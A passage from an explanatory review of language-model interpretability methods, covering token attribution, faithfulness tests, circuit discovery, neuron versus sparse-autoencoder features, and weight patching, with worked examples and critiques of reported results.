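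None of the three quantities can be negative, so HETA cannot distinguish "athlete" from "managers" by sign, although the two words have opposite effects on the output. Unlike the correction that Zhang and Wang added to attribution patching, HETA's curvature term does not include the distance that the part moves during the patch, so it does not estimate the effect of removing the token. Curvature also takes a lot of computation, and Pramanik and colleagues calculated it in only the last six layers of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

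HETA was tested on 2,000 paragraphs that each joined part of a story to a science passage, followed by a question about the science. High scores should therefore be concentrated in the science passage. The alignment measure is the share of the total score on the science passage minus the share on the story. HETA came first on all four models, with values from 4.25 to 5.10. However, the measure as defined cannot exceed 1, so these values must be on some other scale, and only the ranking of the methods is usable.

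HETA did not keep its lead when another group tested it. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on a model that answers questions about images. On one benchmark, MMStar, HETA ranked last on both deletion and insertion when the test covered only image patches, and sixth on deletion and seventh on insertion when it covered patches and words together. HETA's designers built it for text, so these results are not a direct refutation, but they weaken the case for HETA as a general improvement.

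Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP) leaves curvature out and aims for speed. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, begin with the row of the final matrix that produces the target token's logit. They carry this vector backwards through the network, holding the activations at their values from the forward pass, until they have an "effective target" $t_i^{(0)}$ for each position in the prompt. A token's score is then the dot product of its embedding $x_i$ with that vector:

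$$\text{score}_i = x_i \cdot t_i^{(0)}$$

This takes one forward and one backward pass. Unlike RelP, LTP can credit a word for influencing where a head attends as well as what the head copies. It gives each head's value path half the weight and the query and key paths a quarter each.

Jantsch and colleagues measured what happens when the top tokens are deleted and when they are the only ones left. Subtracting the first area from the second gives a total, for which higher is better. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the totals were:

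| Task | LTP | Integrated gradients | Best other method | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing facts (Known 1000) | 28.1 | 14.6 | 19.6 (last-layer attention) | 8.6 |
| Answering from a passage (SQuAD) | 74.8 | 61.6 | 72.4 (mean attention) | 1.8 |
| Judging film reviews (IMDb) | 30.2 | 11.1 | 11.9 (last-layer attention) | 1.5 |

LTP's advantage is large for film reviews, where many words express the sentiment, but small for passages that contain the answer in one place. On those passages, averaging the attention weights did almost as well overall and slightly better on deletion alone. LTP's gain in speed is clearer, since it took 129 seconds on the SQuAD passages and activation patching took 5,371.

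LTP explains a logit rather than a probability, so it would give no credit to a word that makes "does" more likely only by lowering the logit of "do". The method also ignores second-order interactions, and Jantsch and colleagues expect it to be less accurate where several parts have a joint effect.

### When a model reads its own reasoning

All these methods need an extension when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because the answer then depends on the model's earlier tokens as well as the prompt. Suppose a prompt says that Anna has three boxes of four pens and gives away two pens. The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 2 = 10". The final answer depends heavily on the "12" in the first step. If we score only the prompt's direct influence on the last line, the part about boxes looks unimportant, even though the "12" came from it.

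Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, handle this with a graph that has an edge from each piece of text to every later piece that the model generates. Any token attribution method can supply the edge weights. Walker and Ewetz set negative scores to zero and scale the rest so that the weights entering each generated piece add up to 1. For the pens, the weights might be:

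| Generated line | From the boxes sentence | From the giving-away sentence | From "3 × 4 = 12" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3 × 4 = 12" | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| "12 − 2 = 10" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Direct attribution makes the giving-away sentence three times as important to the final line as the boxes sentence. The graph adds the indirect route by multiplying the weights along it. The boxes sentence gets 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64, and the giving-away sentence gets 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36. If $A$ is the matrix of all the edge weights, the total influence along routes of every length is

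$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

The sum has finitely many non-zero terms because no edge points backwards in the text.

Walker and Ewetz tested whether the graph improved on direct attribution, using whole sentences to save computation. The graph did better in all 40 deletion tests on two datasets, one of multi-step questions and one of lists of facts, by an average of 11%. It also did better in all 40 tests on mathematics problems, by an average of 16%. The first 40 tests cover every combination of five scoring methods, two models, two datasets and two versions of the deletion test, so they are far from 40 independent experiments. Some of the margins are also tiny. The area fell from 0.305 to 0.230 in one case, but only from 0.185 to 0.184 in another. Still, such a consistent direction is hard to explain by chance.

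A second experiment used mathematics problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, so the relevant ones were known in advance. The graph identified the relevant sentences better in 17 of 20 comparisons. A method does better on this measure if it spreads its score evenly over the relevant sentences, which makes sense only if they all matter about equally.

The graph discards negative scores, so a sentence that pushes the model away from its answer looks the same as one with no effect. Walker and Ewetz found that keeping the negative scores made the results considerably worse, because positive and negative influences cancel as they pass along the routes.

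Including every route in the sum matters. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, an officer's cap in an image supports the answer through words such as "wearing" and "badge" in the model's reasoning. Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches. Following the single strongest route raised it to 51st, and adding up all the routes raised it to 2nd. Their method also rescales image scores to make them comparable with text scores. Across six benchmarks, the full method lowered the deletion area by 18.0% and raised the insertion area by 7.1%.

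### How the tests can mislead

Deleting a word removes evidence, but it also makes the text strange. "The that the managers like" is unlike almost anything in a model's training data, so the broken English may cause part of the fall in probability. Replacing the word with a plausible alternative reduces this problem. Jantsch and colleagues reduced it differently, by deleting words only from the passages and film reviews and leaving the instructions and question intact.

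Soft perturbation, another attempted remedy, keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, blanks out the rest, and compares the model's output distribution with the original. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this introduces its own bias. An attribution method with higher average scores keeps more of the text, and that alone makes the output closer to the original.

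On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132 on a soft test of whether the kept words suffice, while integrated gradients kept 18 words and got 0.089. Random scores beat every method in the comparison except Huang and Chan's own, which kept 62 words.

Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that their average equals a fixed target. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 keep 1.6 of three words on average. Squaring them gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04, which keep 1.1 words on average and leave the ranking unchanged. After the correction, random scores came last on sufficiency for both models tested, and no single method dominated. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half the words. On the companion test, which removes the important words, random scores still beat three established methods in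 one of the models.

Pramanik and colleagues measured HETA's faithfulness with the uncorrected soft tests. On one task with the model GPT-J, HETA scored 10.3 on the removal version, while the runner-up scored 2.05. Some of that gap could come from the size of HETA's scores rather than the quality of its ranking.

### What complete scores cannot guarantee

Some of these methods also have a more basic limit, which better tests would not remove. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete, as above, if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley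 values, have both properties.

Suppose a user wants to know whether slightly increasing one input would raise or lower the output, and has only the scores to go on. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for any rule the user might adopt,

$$P_{\text{worst}}(\text{correct} \mid \text{output rises}) + P_{\text{worst}}(\text{correct} \mid \text{output falls}) \le 1$$

where each term is the probability of a correct verdict for the least favourable model of that kind. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule can guarantee anything better than guessing.

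A model with one input is enough to show why. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input be 2, and compare two functions:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 3x & \text{if } x \le 1 \\ 4 - x & \text{if } x > 1 \end{cases}$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ are both 0 at the baseline and 2 at the actual input, so completeness forces both scores to be 2. But increasing $x$ slightly from its actual value raises $f$ and lowers $g$. The score doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on the total change from the baseline. The gradient at the input is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$, so it distinguishes them.

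The proof assumes that the input can vary continuously around its actual value, with the baseline at least partly outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a simple piecewise linear function further away. ReLU networks of moderate size are rich enough, but linear models are not, and most attribution methods give correct answers for linear models.

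The theorem concerns the worst case, so integrated gradients and SHAP could still work on a particular trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing at predicting the direction of a change and at detecting whether an input mattered locally. Simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did better on tables of data, but on images they were no better than chance either.

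Words do not vary continuously, but Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to discrete inputs with more than a few values. For token attribution, the practical danger is using a score computed against one baseline to predict the effect of a different replacement. For example, we cannot reliably infer the effect of replacing "athlete" with "athletes" from a complete score for "athlete" against a vector of zeros. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on the relevant changes, which is the method behind the first table in this section.

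Arora, Acharya and colleagues reply that the theorem does not apply to their Matryoshka method, partly because its scores do not have to add up to a particular total. Their main reason is that Bilodeau and colleagues themselves called for methods that optimise the user's task directly, as Matryoshka does. The method is defined for input tokens as well as internal parts. The reply is correct, but it does not guarantee that the method's rankings are reliable. A ranking trained to preserve an answer across a dataset is evidence about which parts preserve that answer, though it may still be a poor guide to the effect of a small change in one prompt.

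### Two mentions of one name

Connecting token scores to the network's internals can recover some of the computation the scores leave out. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) do this in *Every Component Is a Lookup* with a procedure called UNPACK. It starts with the target's logit and divides the credit among the heads and MLP layers that contributed to it. It then divides each component's credit among the earlier components that supplied its input, and continues until all the credit reaches the prompt. UNPACK keeps attention weights and neuron activations fixed at their values from the forward pass. A token's score is the sum of the credit from all the routes that end at it, and each route records which heads it passed through and whether it entered them by the query, key or value.

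Chen and colleagues applied UNPACK to GPT-2 small with prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which should continue with "Alice". They measured how much each "Bob" contributed to predicting "Bob", the wrong answer. The first mention received 22.2% of the prompt's total positive credit and the second 7.3%, although the two tokens are identical.

To interpret the 7.3%, they used control prompts with three different names. In these prompts, the name in the same position as the second "Bob" received 23.9% for predicting itself and 8.7% for predicting an unrelated name. The second "Bob" therefore contributed slightly less to predicting its own name than a name in that position contributes to predicting an unrelated one, so the repetition had slightly more than cancelled the usual tendency to copy a name.

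The routes show how this happens. Earlier patching experiments on this task had identified heads that detect the repeated name, and others that use that information to stop the model from copying it. UNPACK's routes from the second "Bob" pass through the same heads and enter the second group by the value path, as the patching experiments had found. The first mention also received more credit than the second in all five Pythia models that Chen and colleagues tested, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

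Information Flow Routes, an older method than UNPACK, gives a token the same score whichever output a researcher asks about, so in the control prompts it cannot separate copying a name from the effect of its position. A deletion test would hardly have revealed this limitation, because on 300 ordinary sentences UNPACK scored 0.085 and Information Flow Routes scored 0.084, where random rankings score about zero.

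UNPACK's credit still measures contribution rather than causal effect. Components in the first layer received high credit on every prompt, including those with no repeated name, much as a constant bias would. Chen and colleagues could recognise this only because they had control prompts. They had none for another task, in which the model must continue a date range with a later year, so they could not separate the constant contributions from the ones that mattered.

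## Attributing an output to attention heads and neurons

The prompt about Alice and Bob comes from a task called indirect object identification, and GPT-2 small's method of solving it is the best-known circuit made of attention heads. Some heads detect that "Bob" is repeated. At the final "to", a second group of heads uses that output to make later heads attend less to "Bob". The later heads then copy the remaining name, "Alice", into the prediction. A researcher can test each step by disabling the heads responsible and checking whether the step fails.

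### Components and the edges between them

For this explanation, we need to score edges as well as nodes, because the heads that detect the repetition affect the answer through other heads that read their output. The residual stream makes this possible because an experimenter can change one term of the sum that a component reads. Suppose heads B and C both read the output of head A. If B receives the value that A had on the counterpart prompt, while C still receives A's normal value, any change in the answer must have come through the edge from A to B.

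There are many more edges than nodes. The 1,188 heads and MLP layers of Qwen3-4B have about 690,000 edges between them. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe two common ways to search them. Automatic circuit discovery (ACDC) starts with the full graph and deletes an edge whenever the output number stays within a set tolerance, which takes one forward pass per candidate edge. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every edge at once:

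$$s(u \to v) = (x_u - x'_u)^\top \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v}$$

Here $x_u$ and $x'_u$ are the outputs of component $u$ on the normal and counterpart prompts, and $x_v$ is the input of component $v$. This is attribution patching applied to the edge from $u$ to $v$, using the change in $u$'s output and the gradient with respect to $v$'s input.

Scoring edges instead of whole components greatly reduces the error in benchmark results that Arora, Wu and colleagues list for Llama 3.1 on five tasks. The error is the average gap between a circuit's faithfulness and the ideal value of 1, over circuits of all sizes. On indirect object identification, a random ranking has an error of 0.74, attribution patching of whole components has 0.29, and attribution patching of edges has 0.01. The averages over all five tasks are 0.74, 0.45 and 0.08 respectively. A likely reason is that keeping a component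 means keeping all its connections, including those irrelevant to the task.

### Learned features in place of neurons

Even a perfect circuit of heads and MLP layers does not explain what each layer computes. We may learn that layer 21 of Llama 3.1 8B matters for an answer, but each MLP layer in that model contains 14,336 neurons. Scoring the neurons individually would give more detail, though for several years most researchers thought neurons were a poor choice of unit. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes one neuron that responds only to French text and another that is polysemantic, meaning it responds to unrelated inputs, in this case six short phrases. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

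Superposition was the leading explanation. It occurs when a network linearly represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, according to the LessWrong essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied it in very small networks. In superposition, the network gives each concept a direction, and because there are too many directions to all be at right angles, they overlap slightly.

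For example, a network can represent three concepts in two dimensions using directions 120 degrees apart: $A = (1, 0)$, $B = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $C = (-0.5, -0.87)$. It reads each concept by taking the dot product of the activations with that concept's direction and setting any negative result to zero.

| Concepts present | Activations | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
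| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A concept that appears alone can be read perfectly. When A and B appear together, they interfere, and each can be read only at half strength. The network therefore benefits from this arrangement if the concepts rarely occur together, as is true of most pairs of topics in ordinary text. But if the two coordinates are neurons, neither has a single meaning, since the first is positive for A and negative for both B and C. Neurons with mixed meanings do not prove superposition, however, because two concepts in two dimensions also produce them without superposition if the concepts' directions are diagonal to the axes.

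If superposition is the problem, the remedy is to recover the overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $x$ as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time:

$$f = g(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad x = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}} + \varepsilon$$

The numbers in $f$ are the feature activations, $g$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and $\varepsilon$ is the part that the features don't reproduce. In the example above, an ideal SAE would turn the two coordinates back into three features, one for each concept. A transcoder is similar but learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features can replace the layer's neurons in the analysis. Researchers can then score features the same way they score neurons and build circuits from them.

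The error $\varepsilon$ is a serious problem because it has no interpretation and may carry information that the model needs. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model usually made its predictions only as good as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. A circuit of features requires SAEs at several layers, which can make the predictions even worse. Treating the error as another node of the circuit avoids this, but then part of the explanation cannot be interpreted.

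The features also depend on how many the researcher chooses to train. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* describes this number as a knob that sets how finely we see the model. A small set might contain one feature for Texas, while a larger set might split it into features for Texan cities, Texan politics and so on. An attribution score of 0.6 for the Texas feature would then become several smaller scores, although the model had not changed. In a related problem called absorption, a general feature stays inactive in cases that a more specific feature already covers.

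### Verb agreement in about 200 neurons

Neurons have neither problem, since they belong to the original model. Arora, Wu and colleagues therefore asked whether neuron circuits are as large as researchers had assumed. They argue that earlier comparisons used the wrong neurons, because their baseline was the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, after the output matrix had mixed the hidden units together.

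Suppose a single neuron carries the information that the subject of a sentence is plural. In Llama 3.1 8B, the output matrix turns that neuron's activation into a vector of 4,096 numbers, few of which are zero. We can preserve the information by keeping one neuron, but we might have to keep thousands of the output coordinates. Arora, Wu and colleagues suggest that useful information should line up with the neurons because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. No such function acts on the output coordinates, so any other set of axes would work equally well there.

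Their main test uses four kinds of verb-agreement prompt, including "The parents" and "The athlete that the managers like". For each kind, they scored the parts of Llama 3.1 8B on 300 pairs of prompts, kept the highest-scoring parts as the circuit, and evaluated it on 40 new pairs. Two numbers describe the result. Let $m(M)$ be the full model's preference for the correct verb, $m(C)$ the preference when only the circuit works normally, $m(\bar{C})$ the preference when everything except the circuit does, and $m(\varnothing)$ the preference when every candidate part has its average value. Then

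$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. For example, if the full model's preference is 4.0 and ablating every part lowers it to 0.5, a circuit that gives 3.8 on its own has a faithfulness of 3.3/3.5, or 0.94. If the preference falls to 0.6 when only the circuit is ablated, completeness is 0.1/3.5, or 0.03. Completeness here measures how necessary the circuit is, but researchers also use the word for a separate property, that attribution scores add up to the output.

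With integrated gradients as the scoring method, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. With relevance patching, neuron circuits were about as small as SAE circuits. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Neuron circuits were also about 100 times smaller than output-coordinate circuits in Gemma-2-2B, and a test on Gemma-2-9B gave similar results.

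Neuron circuits were also still the smallest when the scoring method used a baseline of zero instead of counterpart prompts. This matters in practice because few behaviours have prompt pairs that match as closely as "The parent" and "The parents".

The distribution of the scores helps explain these results. Neuron scores have more extreme values than those of other units, so a few neurons account for much of the effect. High-scoring neurons also occur throughout the network, whereas high-scoring output coordinates cluster in the last two layers.

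The candidate parts in this test are all MLP neurons, so the attention heads keep working even when the experimenter ablates every neuron outside the circuit. The result therefore shows that 200 neurons are enough for verb agreement when the attention heads are intact, but not that the model needs nothing else. Because a neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes, a circuit for one kind of prompt shows both which neurons are needed and at which positions.

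Arora, Wu and colleagues examined a 500-node circuit for prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have". At "secretaries" and "near", the circuit contains mostly middle-layer neurons that respond to whether a noun is singular or plural. At "cars", where the model predicts the verb, it contains neurons in very late layers for singular or plural verbs. The noun's number and the verb's number therefore appear in different parts of the network, and attention moves information between these positions.

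To connect the neurons, they calculated how much of the output each edge carries. Let $a_{s \to t}$ be the part of neuron $t$'s activation that relevance patching assigns to neuron $s$, let $v_t$ be the whole activation of $t$, and let $a_t$ be the score of $t$ for the output. The flow along the edge is

$$\text{flow}_{s \to t} = \frac{a_{s \to t}}{v_t}\, a_t$$

If $s$ supplies 0.5 of $t$'s activation of 2.0, and $t$ has a score of 0.6, the flow from $s$ to $t$ is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. Counting only direct influence, without routes through intermediate neurons, gave the best results. Edge circuits built from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons passed 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges. That is too many connections for a person to read, although someone could inspect 200 neurons in a few days.

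### From Dallas to Austin

Verb agreement has few steps, so Arora, Wu and colleagues also traced a task that requires an intermediate answer. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model should work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer, so scoring the input tokens could not show whether the model used it.

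They scored every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by its contribution to the five highest logits and kept those that supplied at least 0.5% of the total. After removing 12 neurons by hand, they had a circuit of 257. A language model had already written a description of each neuron from text that activates it. From these, the researchers picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

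The same six groups had appeared in a 2025 study of a different model that used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several layers. This agreement is encouraging but would be more convincing if the researchers, who already knew the earlier groups, had not chosen 23 of the 257 neurons by hand. Some labels are also imprecise. One "Dallas" neuron is automatically described as responding mainly to Houston, and the description of a "say Austin" neuron is about words ending in "un".

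Interventions give better evidence. Scaling the activations of a group up or down changed the model's top prediction for every group except "state", and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. So the model seems to use an internal representation of Texas to produce the answer "Austin", and a small number of neurons encode it. Relevance patching treats attention weights as constants, so it doesn't explain why the attention heads moved this information to the end of the prompt.

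### Can people read neurons?

A circuit of 200 neurons is a useful explanation only if someone can say what the neurons do. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) describes two discouraging early results, both from 2023. When Anthropic rated neurons in a one-layer model on a 14-point scale, the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

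Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now argues that both results were misleading and that neurons in current models are mostly readable. In most current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers and can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The two signs may mean different things, so Cammarata counts them as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

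These percentages depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* whose weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines. A strict rater might count these as three topics, while a lenient one might count them as a single topic with offshoots. Cammarata takes the lenient view because neurons seem to acquire their offshoots by "recursive generalization". One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step followed from the one before, though someone who saw only the final neuron would think it mixed unrelated things.

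The argument against superposition comes mainly from image models. If networks mix concepts because they lack room, smaller networks should mix more. Cammarata trained versions of an image classifier over a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones instead had broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars rather than many for specific kinds of car. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but changing the architecture while keeping the size and training data the same raised the share to 99–100%. This is good evidence that some famous examples of mixed neurons had another cause, though an image classifier has far fewer things to represent than a language model.

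*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion study, tested language-model neurons more systematically. It used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero on every forward pass raised the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. Neurons therefore affect the model's predictions mostly through their strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

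Tigges and colleagues then traced both which earlier neurons drive each neuron's activation and which later neurons use its output, and grouped the cases into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with far more causal influence than the rest. Given only a written description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since random text is rarely related to a neuron's topic. Simulating the activation token by token is harder. When simulated values replaced the real ones at high activations, they repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron that could be repaired. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

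*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons add to the residual stream. A neuron may respond to many different inputs and still add the same thing each time. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for instance, one neuron adds "John" both for a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). The neuron's automatic description misses this connection because it covers only when the neuron activates.

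Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to interpret what a neuron adds. The J-lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), shows which concepts a model is ready to put into words. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network.

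This result is compatible with the 2023 evidence, because the neuron that responds to six unrelated phrases shows mixed inputs, while Shone and Dunlap's 1% describes outputs. The words "at once" also matter, because a neuron that adds one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative never adds both together. A clear output also doesn't explain why the neuron was active. To predict whether the "John" neuron will affect a new prompt, we still need to know which inputs activate it, and neurons look most mixed in their inputs.

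Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent related concepts. A researcher could therefore understand each neuron and still have trouble explaining how they produce the fact together.

### How far the new results reach

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) responds to the claim that few neurons matter at a time by measuring how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense models, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1. Larger models therefore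 need a smaller share of their neurons, but they are harder to interpret in full because that share contains more neurons.

Tigges and colleagues had also left out one expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, Tigges and colleagues' rule kept about 18% of the model's active neurons rather than 7.8%, and ranking all the neurons together lowered this to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how tokens were sorted before reaching them. Sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering method made neurons look almost as selective as the model's own router did. This finding may not apply to the Goodfire model, where routing depends much less on the token's identity.

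A 2.9% rise in loss may also be more serious than it sounds. Bushnaq objected to SAEs on the grounds that a small rise in a good model's loss can undo much of its training, and the same reasoning applies to deleting weak activations. These activations may matter a great deal together even if each is unimportant.

The choice of text could also affect the results. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes testing neuron descriptions on several kinds of input, such as gibberish, prompts that teach the model a new pattern, and attempts to get around its safety training. Explanations would be most valuable for these inputs, because reading the prompt is least likely to tell us what the model will do.

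Some of the disagreement disappears if superposition occurs in one part of the network but not another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not among MLP neurons, where interference would create too much noise. This is plausible given that Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 458,752 neurons across its 32 layers, all writing to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. The neurons must therefore share dimensions of the stream even if each neuron has only one meaning.

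Anthropic's researchers do not all favour neurons. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes neurons as polysemantic. It replaces the MLP of a one-layer model with a transcoder, plus an error term, and reports that connections between the transcoder's features are generally easier to interpret than connections between neurons. Tiny models may be a special case, as Cammarata's smaller image networks suggest, but the paper compares features and neurons directly, which most studies favouring neurons do not. The verb-agreement experiments also compare them directly, but they measure the size of circuits rather than how easily people can interpret them.

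Interpreting a vector as a concept is risky, whether it comes from a neuron or an SAE. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Two other vectors each steered towards a different task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated one. The first result shows that changing a vector's size can change the kind of effect it has, so we can't assume that a neuron which adds "John" at one activation does the same at ten times that activation. However, Hewitt trained these vectors specially, so the experiment does not show that neurons behave this way in normal use.

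### Intermediate steps, one set of inputs at a time

Neuron attribution can show that a model uses different neurons for different kinds of task, even when nobody has interpreted the individual neurons. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) used attribution patching to find the top 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. The top neurons of two tasks overlapped by an average of 12.9% when the tasks came from the same domain and 3.0% when they came from different domains. Ablating a task's top neurons harmed performance far more on tasks in the same domain than on tasks in other domains.

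With an overlap of 12.9%, most of the top neurons for one task are missing from the list for a related task. A neuron that is inactive on the chosen prompts scores zero, even if it matters on others. The circuit for Dallas contains neurons for Texas, so a question about a city in another state would need a new trace. Averaging over many prompts gives a more general ranking, but only for prompts of that kind.

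The same limit applies when we use a circuit to identify a neuron's role. Tigges and colleagues describe a Colorado neuron with a rare second role involving tornadoes. A researcher might find this neuron in a circuit for questions about state capitals and correctly label it "Colorado", but the circuit would not show that the neuron, with the same weights, also helps the model write about storms.

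## Finding which weights carry a behaviour

Attributing a behaviour to weights means finding what training left in the model, rather than which units are active on a prompt. Researchers either copy weights from one version of a model into another and check whether the behaviour transfers too, or train a mask that selects the weights the behaviour needs.

### Where a behaviour is visible and where it is stored

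An attention head can be essential to an answer without storing anything about the task, because it may only collect or amplify what earlier weights produced. Take an invented model with one early neuron and one head:

$$n = \text{relu}(wx), \qquad y = un$$

The head doubles the neuron's activation, so $u = 2$. Suppose that fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, raises $w$ from 1 to 3 and leaves $u$ alone. For $x = 1$, the output rises from 2 to 6. To find the cause, we can take the original model and change one thing at a time:

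| Change to the original model | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Give the neuron its fine-tuned activation | 6 |
| Give the head its fine-tuned output | 6 |
| Give the neuron its fine-tuned weight | 6 |
| Give the head its fine-tuned weight | 2 |

Patching activations attributes the new behaviour equally to the neuron and the head. Only the weight swaps show that training stored it in the neuron, not the head.

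*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in real models. Patching the residual stream overwrites everything that has accumulated there. At an early layer, this may remove information the model needs to select what to fetch from other positions, and at a late layer, information that attention has already fetched. Either way, the result does not show whether a component extracted a fact or only passed it on.

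### Swapping weights between two models

Weight Patching (Sun and colleagues, April 2026) applies the weight swap from the table to full-sized models. It needs two models with the same architecture, one of which shows the behaviour more strongly. Sun and colleagues used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. They studied the behaviour of following instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or answering entirely in capital letters.

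No single next token shows whether a model is following such an instruction, so Sun and colleagues needed an internal yardstick. They ran the tuned model on prompts with the instruction and on the same prompts without it, and averaged the difference between the residual vectors at one chosen position:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[z(x_i \text{ with instruction}) - z(x_i \text{ without})\big]$$

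They computed this direction at each layer and kept the layer where adding $v$ to the base model best restored the behaviour. In the 3-billion-parameter model, this was layer 17 of 28. The measure $F(M, x)$ is the similarity between $v$ and model $M$'s residual vector at that layer for prompt $x$.

To score a component $c$, they copied its tuned weights into the base model and measured how much of the gap between the two models this closed:

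$$E_w(c) = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \frac{F(M_{\text{base}} \text{ with } c \text{ tuned},\, x) - F(M_{\text{base}}, x)}{F(M_{\text{tuned}}, x) - F(M_{\text{base}}, x)}$$

If the similarity is 0.20 in the base model and 0.70 in the tuned one, and swapping one neuron's weights raises it to 0.25, the swap closes 10% of the gap.
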